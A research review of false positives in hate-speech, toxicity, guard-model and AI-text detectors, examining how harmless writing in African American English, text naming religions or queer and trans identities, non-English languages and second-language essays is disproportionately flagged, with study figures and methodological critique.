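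Labels may depend on whether the labeller speaks the dialect, which is not the same as being Black. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions that three AAE speakers and nine non-speakers saw in tweets from Los Angeles. The n-word affected the non-speakers' labels more strongly, and the non-speakers saw more disgust in AAE tweets, but the AAE speakers saw more anger. The anger result doesn't fit the idea that non-speakers simply read more hostility into AAE, although three speakers are too few to settle the matter.

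### Swearing, reclaimed slurs and grammar

One post that participants rated in 2021 was "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". A detector would be right to flag it for profanity but not as a threat. Much of the research on AAE concerns labels such as "offensive", which in the Davidson dataset can cover any text with a swear word. If AAE speakers on Twitter swear more, part of the gap between the dialects reflects real differences in vocabulary, and it may be of little use for judging detectors that look for violence.

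In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022), Harris, Halevy and colleagues tried to separate the effects of swearing and grammar. They trained one classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset, and took about 6,000 AAE tweets containing swear words. A program replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning, so that "her ass" became "her butt". The share of tweets that the Davidson classifier labelled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. The share that the Founta classifier labelled "hate" fell from 28% to 5%, and the share it labelled "abusive" fell from 68% to 51%.

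Swear words matter a lot, but most of the cleaned-up tweets still received a negative label. Some of the remaining flags may be due to clumsy replacements. When the researchers checked 50 tweets by hand, the program had removed all the swearing and kept the meaning in only 78% of them. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and confirmed that removing swear words reduces flags, but they found that how much it does so depends heavily on the replacement words.

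Harris and colleagues searched 50,000 AAE tweets for grammatical features such as "finna", "ain't" and the habitual "be", as in "he be working out". The first classifier labelled 28.5% of all the tweets as offensive, and between 25% and 29% of the tweets with each type of feature. The researchers concluded that these types of grammar have little effect. That is true within AAE, but they compared AAE tweets only with other AAE tweets, so the test could not reveal whether a classifier penalised everything that looked like AAE. Kim and colleagues found that rewriting harmless image descriptions in AAE doubled one filter's false positives, which suggests that grammar and spelling can matter even where there is presumably no swearing.

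Hate-speech detectors wrongly flag reclaimed slurs more often than ordinary swearing. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it once insulted now use among themselves without hostility. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Röttger and colleagues of four detectors, two of them commercial. The detectors passed almost all of the harmless sentences with ordinary profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea," but only 18–40% of those with reclaimed slurs.

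Davidson and colleagues examined tweets that contained the n-word with a final "a". The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled more than 99% of them as hateful or offensive, whether they were in AAE or white-aligned English. The disparity arose because the word appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets but only 0.15% of the white-aligned ones.

The same classifier flagged about 22% of all AAE tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing this form of the n-word or "bitch", the two words could account for only about a quarter of that gap. Other swear words must account for some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much comes from innocent features of the dialect.

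### How reliable inferred dialect is

Most of these studies estimate dialect with Blodgett and colleagues' model, so the same swear words may raise both a tweet's estimated probability of being AAE and its chance of being labelled offensive.

Sap and colleagues tested for this by removing the tweets that contained a particular word, recalculating the correlations, and repeating the process for every word in the vocabulary. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the one between AAE and the label "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after they removed tweets containing the n-word ending in "a". This test can rule out a single word as the cause, but not swearing in general.

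A better check is to ask people about their race. The same researchers ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. They compared the results with those for tweets sorted by inferred dialect:

| Average estimated probability | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Black authors | White authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive (Davidson dataset) | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
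| Abusive (Founta dataset) | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The ratio is about 2.1 between the dialects and 1.5 between the races. Both may well be right, because dialect is only a rough guide to race. The correlation between the model's estimate of AAE and an author's reported race was 0.21. The ratio by race better reflects what Black users experience as a group, while the ratio by dialect better reflects what happens to someone who writes in AAE. Neither ratio measures how many of the tweets were harmless.

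The disparities can also be much smaller in everyday text than in datasets full of abuse. Perspective's toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.45 with AAE in the Founta dataset, but only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets. Their correlation with the author being Black was 0.04. The last two correlations are small, though statistically significant in samples this large.

### Newer systems and other harms

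Most of this evidence is old for AI research, and the 2019 classifiers were tiny compared with today's language models. More recent studies show that the problem persists, but few measure how often text is flagged.

Ghimire tested an older toxicity classifier that scores several kinds of abuse separately, as well as overall toxicity. The average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high for tweets in African American English (AAE) as for those in standard English. The average "threat" score was 0.008 for AAE and 0.006 for standard English. This rare direct evidence about threats is mildly reassuring, but an average can hide a gap among the highest scores, which lead to flags.

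Using language models instead of people to label training data does not remove the bias. When researchers had GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate-speech datasets, classifiers trained on those labels still had a higher false positive rate for AAE. Mentioning the dialect had made human labellers more lenient in 2019, but it made the language models harsher, so this remedy may worsen the bias when models do the labelling.

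Dorn and colleagues studied emotion recognition, which companies use for tasks such as analysing product reviews and monitoring well-being. They relied only on AAE speakers to judge which emotions were present in tweets with many AAE features, which avoids some of the labelling problems of the earlier studies. Measured against these judgements, a popular emotion model called SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of the tweets with many AAE features and 25% of the others. GPT-4o mini made far fewer mistakes overall, but was still almost three times as likely to wrongly detect anger in the AAE tweets as in the others. SpanEmo's rates are high partly because the researchers counted any score of 0.05 or more as a detection. They also had fewer people label each AAE tweet than each of the others, which could affect the comparison.

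A threat detector could make a mistake similar to a false detection of anger, though detecting anger does not itself flag a user or close their account.

Other studies examine how language models characterize AAE speakers or how well they serve them. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models made negative judgements about people when only their dialect suggested that they were Black. When a prompt mentioned race openly, the same models produced comparatively positive stereotypes. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), which suggests that training had suppressed open racism but left prejudice about dialect in place. Those models are now several generations old. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), which examined answers to questions in AAE, found that a version of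 Llama 3.1 without safeguards adapted its style to the dialect more than the standard version did, so safety training may sometimes reduce differences in treatment.

Negative associations with a dialect don't necessarily lead to more refusals. Haq and Saldías found that two open models refused fewer requests when the instructions were in AAE. They also describe research by Deas and colleagues, which found that the filters developers use to remove toxic or poor-quality text from language model training data removed a disproportionate amount of AAE. AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Wrongly filtering out this text is also a kind of false positive, which doesn't harm users directly but leaves future models with even fewer examples of ordinary AAE.

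There seems to be no published test of how often current guard models flag harmless AAE. Kim and colleagues tested filters that screen requests for images, not conversations. Sabadin and colleagues tested two guard models in eleven languages but did not include AAE. Both of those guard models are openly available, so anyone with a few thousand harmless messages written by AAE speakers could measure this.

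## Words that name religions and other identities

Detectors can also wrongly flag a message because of its topic, especially when it names a religion or another group that abusive texts often mention. Members of that group presumably mention it more often than others, so they may receive more false flags.

### How a name becomes a warning sign

The classic account comes from researchers at Jigsaw. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the researchers' test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

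share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic = 3% × 9.6% / 0.5% ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives about 19% for "Muslim" and 9% for "atheist". The figure for "atheist" is no higher than for comments in general. If "gay" occurs mostly in insults in the training data, a classifier can reduce its training errors by raising the score whenever the word appears. The data has too few harmless examples for the classifier to learn when that is a mistake.

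To test this explanation, the researchers expanded the training data with 4,620 Wikipedia passages, nearly all harmless, that contained the affected words. They trained a control version of the classifier with 4,620 random passages instead. They then tested both versions on sentences such as "I am […]" and "I hate all […]", filling the gap with dozens of identity terms. The targeted passages reduced the differences between the terms' false positive rates by 29%, while the random ones increased them slightly. The classifier still ranked ordinary comments about as well. The imbalance in the data was therefore at least part of the cause, but correcting it left most of the disparity in place.

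Dixon and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, people who write about gay topics are at a disadvantage. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" appear sooner than other harmless comments. An assistant that refuses flagged requests is much closer to the website that deletes comments.

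Adding a word to a blocklist can have the same effect without any machine learning. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two lists that developers use to clean the training data of language models. One, known as Shutterstock, consists of sexual vocabulary. Earlier research they cite found that such lists remove non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators. Similarly, a detector may classify Arabic religious vocabulary as support for terrorism.

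Omissions from a list also affect what it flags. The other list, Hatebase, contains mainly racist and misogynist slurs and few words about transgender people. It was less likely to flag sentences that mentioned transgender people than sentences that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people.

### "I am Muslim"

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2022) tested how detectors of offensive speech respond to the names of religions and other groups. Because most such detectors are proprietary, the agency built nine of its own, three each in English, German and Italian, and trained them on public collections of social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. In each language, the simplest detector relied only on which words occurred, the second also used known relationships between word meanings, and the third was an adapted version of a pre-trained language model.

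The agency then put the names of different groups into nine sentence templates, some harmless and some offensive. This produced more than 7,300 sentences in English and about twice as many in each of the other languages, where the names have masculine and feminine forms. On average, the English detectors flagged 60% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, 51% of those about gay people and 38% of those about Jews. The rates for Christians and Buddhists were very low. In Italian, the rates for Muslims, Jews and several other groups were between 66% and 85%. In German, the detectors flagged at least a third of the harmless sentences about Muslims and a larger share of those about refugees.

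Even a plain statement of the writer's religion received very different scores. The table shows the average estimated probability that the sentence was offensive, using the masculine forms in German and Italian:

| Sentence | English | German | Italian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I am Buddhist" | 11% | 18% | 30% |
| "I am Christian" | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| "I am Jewish" | 33% | 18% | 67% |
| "I am Muslim" | 72% | 23% | 78% |

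The Italian feminine form of "I am Muslim" scored 90%. The low English score for "I am Christian" may be partly because Christian is also a first name.

The detectors behind these averages disagreed widely. The three English detectors scored "I am Jewish" at 9%, 5% and 86%, and the highest score came from the pre-trained language model. Pre-training can therefore introduce a bias of its own. In Italian it helped, because the language model gave low scores to statements about being Christian or Jewish that the simplest detector scored very highly.

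Relying on names also made the detectors better at catching abuse of the groups they over-flagged. The English detectors missed about 11–20% of offensive sentences about Muslims, gay people and Jews, but around half of those about most other groups.

Two of the test sentences were about killing, which makes them more relevant to threat detection. The English detectors gave a higher score to "I hate if someone thinks that all […] should be killed" than to "I think that all […] should be killed", probably because of the word "hate". A threat detector with this flaw would flag people for condemning violence.

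FRA warns that its results may not apply to other detectors. But *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns in products that companies sell or give away. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent about five million queries to the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. In one experiment, they replaced a minority group's name with a majority group's and compared the scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) had used such swaps to show that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic.

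All five services gave higher hate scores to harmless sentences with LGBTQIA+ terms. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to push some harmless sentences over a threshold. Amazon's service had the largest bias against words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's was the least biased overall. But sentences often scored lower with words for Latin American people than with words for white people in their place.

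Such associations could arise from training data. In HateXplain, one of the four datasets the researchers used, people had labelled 85% of the sentences containing the researchers' neutral identity words as hate speech. A classifier trained on similar data would have the problem that Dixon and colleagues described seven years earlier.

### The name or the rest of the sentence

A high false positive rate for text about a group doesn't prove that the group's name is the cause. Google's service had a false positive rate of up to 99% for statements about Jewish and disabled people in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset. But it flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people, half of which were toxic, so it barely distinguished toxic statements from harmless ones. It also flagged 39% of harmless statements across the whole dataset. Its false positive rates were also extreme for statements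 about Muslims, but replacing the word "Muslim" with a majority term had no large effect. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" were responsible, but they didn't establish this.

The same difficulty affects the recent evidence on guard models. Stranisci and colleagues took sentences from a large public collection of web pages and compared how often seven systems flagged mentions of transgender and cisgender people:

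| System | Type | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutterstock | Blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | Blocklist | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| DOLMA | Classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | Guard model | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guard model | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 43.6% | 68.3% |

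The researchers conclude that all the filters and guard models over-flag marginalised groups, but for transgender people, their figures support this only for the three guard models and one blocklist. The two classifiers treated the groups almost alike.

These percentages are also not false positive rates, because the researchers calculated them only from sentences that at least one of the first four systems had already flagged, and some of those sentences were harmful. The selection may have brought in more sexual content about transgender people than about cisgender people. About 77% of the transgender mentions contained a word from the Shutterstock list, compared with 49% of the cisgender ones, a ratio of 1.6. The guard models have similar ratios, at 1.8 for Llama-Guard, 1.5 for MD-Judge and 1.6 for Qwen3Guard. If the guard models reacted only to listed words, and equally in both groups,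 the difference in vocabulary would explain the whole gap for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and about three-quarters of it for Llama-Guard. That assumption is extreme, and some listed words may themselves refer to transgender people, but the study can't separate a reaction to transgender people from a reaction to sexual vocabulary.

Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned people from Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of these sentences contained a word from the Shutterstock list, so the sample was probably mostly sexual content.

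In the same study, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. These percentages are not error rates, which would put the guard models' precision below 10%, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked the students whether to remove a text from training data, rather than whether an assistant should respond to it. One sentence marked for keeping advertised call girls in Hyderabad. Deleting it could make sex workers less visible, but a guard model could reasonably flag it in a chat. The students agreed about 85% of the time, and two people can't represent the range of views on such questions. The study did not cover religion.

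Wang and Song avoided the problem of differing content by using the same wording for each group. They took 421 sentence templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, from HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. They then inserted the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026, they had four language models from Chinese developers classify the resulting sentences, along with the rest of HateCheck.

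Across all the harmless statements in HateCheck, GLM-5.3-Flash had a false positive rate of 10.4% for Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. On the shared templates, its rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other six groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The difference is smaller there mostly because the shared templates leave out reclaimed slurs, for which other groups have no equivalent sentences. Those slurs caused eight of the model's 13 false positives on statements about Black people. The remaining difference comes from at most five sentences, which are too few to show much.

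A current language model seems much less likely than an older classifier to flag a sentence merely because it names a religion. FRA's English detectors wrongly flagged 60% of harmless sentences about Muslims, while GLM-5.3-Flash flagged at most 3.6%. However, the two studies used different test sentences, and neither tested threat detectors.

### Missed abuse of women

Group names still affected how the models classified hateful sentences. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations for these misses often described the hostility as personal dislike. Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that explicitly included abuse based on sex, but the gaps did not shrink by a statistically significant amount.

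GLM-5.3-Flash treated "I really am just going to murder that woman" as an exaggerated expression of frustration, but treated the same sentence about a trans person as an explicit threat. The comparison isn't perfectly neutral, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity and makes a hateful motive more plausible. The distinction is therefore defensible for a hate-speech detector, but it would be a serious mistake for a threat detector, because both sentences state an intention to kill. It would also make someone joking about a trans person more likely to be falsely flagged than someone making the same joke about a woman.

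### Whether flagging reclaimed slurs harms a group

Wang and Song accept that flagging reclaimed slurs has a downside, but they do not regard it as evidence that a model applies different standards to different groups. A company could similarly defend its detector by arguing that it treats a word the same whoever writes it, and that anyone can choose another word.

That defence ignores that some groups use these words more than others. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues examined, the n-word with a final "a" was 15 times as common in African American English (AAE) as in white-aligned English. Suppose all these uses were harmless, and a detector flagged every one and nothing else. Its false positive rate would be 15 times as high for AAE tweets. But a test with identical sentences would show no difference, because it excludes things that mainly one group says.

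It isn't always reasonable to ask people to choose another word, either. Sabadin and colleagues reproduce one of HateCheck's harmless sentences, "We fought hard for queer rights." Avoiding slurs wouldn't always prevent high toxicity scores. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that two toxicity classifiers gave their highest scores to examples with reclaimed slurs but scored some other slang just as highly. The researchers suspect that the classifiers confuse one term of praise with the misogynistic insult it resembles.

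The strongest reason to flag even friendly slurs is that other readers may not know how the writer meant them. That reason applies to social networks, but a private message to an AI assistant has no other readers. A friendly slur is also not evidence of planned violence, so it is hard to see whom a flag would protect. Flagging would mostly burden the groups that reclaimed the words, which makes it a group harm even if the detector never reacts to a group's name.

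Language models still have this problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. No system's labels reliably matched the judgments of members of the affected communities about which uses were reclaimed, and all eight systems did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

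The communities' own judgements are an imperfect standard. At least five community members labelled each post, and they did not always agree, so *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which produced the data, kept every individual label. It also asked the labellers to assume that each post's author belonged to the group, which a detector usually cannot determine.

A company could try to infer whether a user belongs to the group a slur targets. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and its author's profile how likely the author is to be LGBTQ+, and uses the estimate to recognise reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The system performed about as well as a standard model without this estimate. An AI company that adopted this approach would be inferring its users' sexual orientation to treat them fairly, with no demonstrated gain in accuracy.

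## Languages, local dialects and second-language writers

A harmless message can be more likely to be flagged in one language than in another, even if it contains no slur and names no group. The detector may have been trained on too little text in the language, or it may be using a bad translation. A message in a local dialect may go to a reviewer who knows only the standard language, or to a model trained only on it. A company may scan one language automatically and rely on user complaints for another.

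### How language changes error rates

Much of the training data for safety classifiers is in English, and developers often translate it to cover other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a guard model whose developers at first translated only harmful requests. Almost every training text in a non-Latin script was therefore harmful, and the model learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating harmless requests as well reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

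A lack of data can also lower the false positive rate if the detector recognises almost nothing in a language. That is why the keyword list that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged so few harmless Arabic sentences.

Training data for small languages may also be worse. The HaloGuard developers used a language model to check whether translated harmful requests had kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, an Ethiopian language, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that had passed other accuracy checks, including manual review. The developers switched off this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so mistranslations in these languages were more likely to end up in the training data.

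A company can avoid training a classifier in every language by translating users' messages into English first, but the classifier then inherits the translator's mistakes. Even a perfect threat classifier would flag a harmless message that had been mistranslated as a threat. An affectionate phrase in Levantine Arabic literally means "may you bury me", and a classifier could easily misread a word-for-word translation of it. In 2017, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian building worker because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

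Translation can also change a message's tone. The HaloGuard developers found that language models tend to turn slang into clean, formal prose unless instructed otherwise. A joking threat between friends might then read like a serious one.

Posts can be misread when a system identifies their language but not their dialect. For example, software that labels every dialect of Arabic as "Arabic" could send a Palestinian post to a Moroccan reviewer, who may misunderstand it because spoken Arabic varies so much. If the reviewer's mistakes become training data, a classifier may repeat them, as can happen with African American English (AAE).

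The fourth cause is uneven coverage, which can produce a disparity without any difference in accuracy. Suppose people write a million harmless posts in each of two languages, and a company has a classifier for only the first, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier wrongly flags 1,000 posts in the first language and none in the second. The company will also miss more harmful posts in the second language, so speakers of that language get fewer false accusations but less protection.

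### Error rates of multilingual guard models

The HaloGuard developers published false positive rates by language group for two sizes of their model:

| Language group | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Mostly European languages | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Languages in Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 52.6% |
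| Indic languages | 68.5% | 60.7% |

The model also missed more harmful requests in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The smaller version missed 5.8% in the first group and 8.7% in the second, compared with 0.3% in English. A difference in thresholds can't explain both more false positives and more missed requests, so the model must be worse at telling harmful and harmless requests apart in these languages.

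The developers compare these rates with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from a different set of English tests and makes every other group look much worse than English. The 22.1% is probably the fairer comparison, because it seems to come from the same benchmark as the other rates, PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages. The developers report averages of 23.9% and 19.2% for the two models, and the rates in the table produce exactly these averages when each group is weighted by its number of languages in that benchmark. Hindi is the benchmark's only Indic language and Thai its only Southeast Asian one, so the two highest rates probably describe Hindi and Thai alone. The model's training data also covers seven African languages, for which the developers give no error rates.

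The researchers attribute the high false-positive rates to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. But the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and the model made far fewer false flags in those languages, so the cause is unclear.

Other guard models make many mistakes too. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on requests in 13 language settings, which a language model wrote directly in each language. The harmless requests were hard cases, made by changing a harmful request just enough to reverse its intent. Llama-Guard-3-1B flagged 46% of the harmless requests and 46% of the harmful ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. The open model gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 94% of the harmful requests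 but flagged 27% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless requests, but it caught only 1% of the harmful ones.

Some of the misses arose because Zhao and colleagues defined harm by regional AI regulations, which most of the models did not receive. The false positive rates combine all 13 settings, so they cannot show whether rates were higher for speakers of one language than for others.

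### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

In May 2021, the planned eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem set off protests, followed by fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were restricting their posts, while other groups complained about antisemitism and incitement on the platforms. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions on both platforms, called for an independent inquiry into whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias.

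In September 2022, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) published a review, commissioned by Meta, of the company's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, examined individual cases, and analysed internal data on enforcement by reviewers and software. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine. It also found that Meta's systems were much more likely to detect potentially violating content before anyone reported it if the content was in Arabic.

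BSR attributed the gap in proactive detection largely to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and to its rules incorporating US legal obligations concerning terrorist organisations. Meta also missed more violations in Hebrew because it lacked this classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers shortly before the crisis. However, it wrongly removed some Israeli content and left up some Arabic incitement against Israelis.

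BSR's review is good evidence that Arabic speakers suffered more wrongful removals, but it can't show how many more, because BSR judged Meta's data not good enough for detailed disclosure and published no figures. Nor can it show whether a harmless Arabic post was more likely to be removed than a harmless Hebrew one, which would require comparing false positive rates. Wrongful removals per user also depend on how much people post, and BSR had no data on how much content in each language broke the rules.

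BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and the training data came from reviewers who may not have understood it. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Hebrew is more standardised, and its reviewers were very likely to know both the language and the local context. Caseloads rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers for either language.

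In one of the worst mistakes, a worker at one of Meta's contractors added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while updating it from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. No classifier or dialect was involved. Posts with the hashtag disappeared from search results. Many of them were about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered during prayers on 7 May. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta explained the error the next day.

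A wrongful removal could also add a strike to the user's account, and strikes made posts less visible. Users who did not appeal kept their strikes.

The penalties were especially severe under Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, which banned praise of listed groups. Meta treated breaches of this policy as more serious than incitement to violence. Palestinians were more likely to break it, even in ordinary political discussion, because Hamas governed Gaza and the policy made no exception for praising how a listed group governed. BSR also noted that official terrorist lists around the world focus disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim.

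BSR found no sign that Meta intended to harm or benefit either group, but it found several instances of unintentional bias, which it defined as policies that may appear neutral but affect some people differently. That definition resembles indirect discrimination, although BSR drew no legal conclusions. Whether a law protects people on grounds of language is a separate question.

### Meta's response

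In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Meta's director of human rights, Sissons, announced that the company would carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and would study whether another six were feasible. Meta had already launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and made expert teams responsible for approving blocked keywords. According to The Intercept, the one recommendation it rejected was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. In a footnote to its response, Meta denied that publishing the response meant it agreed with BSR's findings.

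The Hebrew classifier makes scanning more equal, but it doesn't help an Arabic speaker whose harmless post triggers the Arabic classifier. It probably also creates new false positives in Hebrew.

In March 2024, the Oversight Board advised Meta to end its blanket ban on calling anyone on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated into English as "martyr". Meta had presumed that the word was praise, and believed that it led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Board pointed out that people also use "shaheed" in news reports and academic discussion, and for victims of violence or accidents. It recommended that Meta remove posts calling a listed person "shaheed" only if they also contained a signal of violence, such as an image of a weapon, or broke another rule. Meta agreed that July to lift the ban.

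The rule was in effect a mistranslation, because it gave a word with several meanings only the one that counted as a violation. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, since a post removed under this rule was a correct detection by Meta's own standard.

In its final update on the BSR recommendations in December 2025, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 as fully implemented. It had previously counted four of the 16 under "no further action", and considered that it had already been doing them before the review.

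Meta's most relevant change was a system, launched in November 2024, that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes sending it to the reviewers most likely to understand it. This addresses one of the causes BSR identified. Meta expects the system to reduce errors but gave no error rates from before or after the change. Meta also dropped recommendations to explain more specifically why a post earned a strike and to track how much hateful content targets particular groups, such as Muslims or Jews.

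### What accuracy reports in the European Union leave out

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official language of the member states, which could in principle reveal gaps between languages. Neither Arabic nor Hebrew is one of these languages, so the law would not have required the figures that BSR lacked, even for Arabic speakers living in Europe.

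Platforms often don't provide even the required figures. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use the EU's standard templates. They count four platforms that reported accuracy by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn 22 and X only seven. (Elsewhere, the study describes LinkedIn's figures as broken down by country, so the correct number may be three.) Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest provided neither breakdown. Snapchat explained that it generally does not track the language of content. But a figure for Belgium, for example, combines Dutch, French and German with every other language people use there.

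Facebook's overall figures for its automated moderation were a precision of 0.96 and a recall, or detection rate, of 0.52. This does not mean that Facebook wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts. By the identity that Chouldechova applied to COMPAS, the false positive rate also depends on the base rate, p:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × 0.04/0.96 × 0.52

| Share of posts that break the rules | False flags per million harmless posts |
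| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | about 22 |
| 1% | about 220 |
| 5% | about 1,140 |

A classifier could have the same precision and recall in two languages and still be ten times as likely to flag a harmless post in one as in the other.

The platforms also reported a third figure, accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that were right. If all three figures came from the same sample, anyone could use them to calculate the base rate and then the false positive rate. TikTok's figures give a base rate of about 96%, so TikTok must have either tested its system on a sample consisting almost entirely of violations or combined figures from different samples. Snapchat's calculation is impossible because no base rate fits its three figures. A system with its reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.95 would be right at least 89% of the time, whatever the mix of posts, but Snapchat reported an accuracy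 of 84%.

The law does not define "accuracy", as Agarwal and colleagues point out, and this makes such puzzles more likely. The researchers, who work for Meta, add that the people who measure precision usually share a rulebook and training with the system they are checking. If reviewers misread a dialect, auditors with the same training may count a wrongful removal as correct.

### Essays by second-language writers

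People who write in a second language face a similar problem with programs that try to detect AI-written text. Schools and journals use these programs to look for cheating, so a false positive can lead to an accusation of misconduct.

The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on human-written essays. Of these, 91 were written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 were by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American essays. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

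The researchers suspected that the cause was low perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text has a perplexity of 20 if a language model gives every word in it a probability of 1 in 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, so many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. People with a limited vocabulary also tend to choose common words, and the 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the others.

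To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the essays. When it made the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose from 5% to 57%. The detectors therefore flagged the TOEFL essays less often after rewriting, even though the new versions contained more AI-written text.

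The size of the original gap is less certain. The samples were small, and the two groups differed in age, topic and reason for writing, as well as in native language. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model that was already old in 2023.

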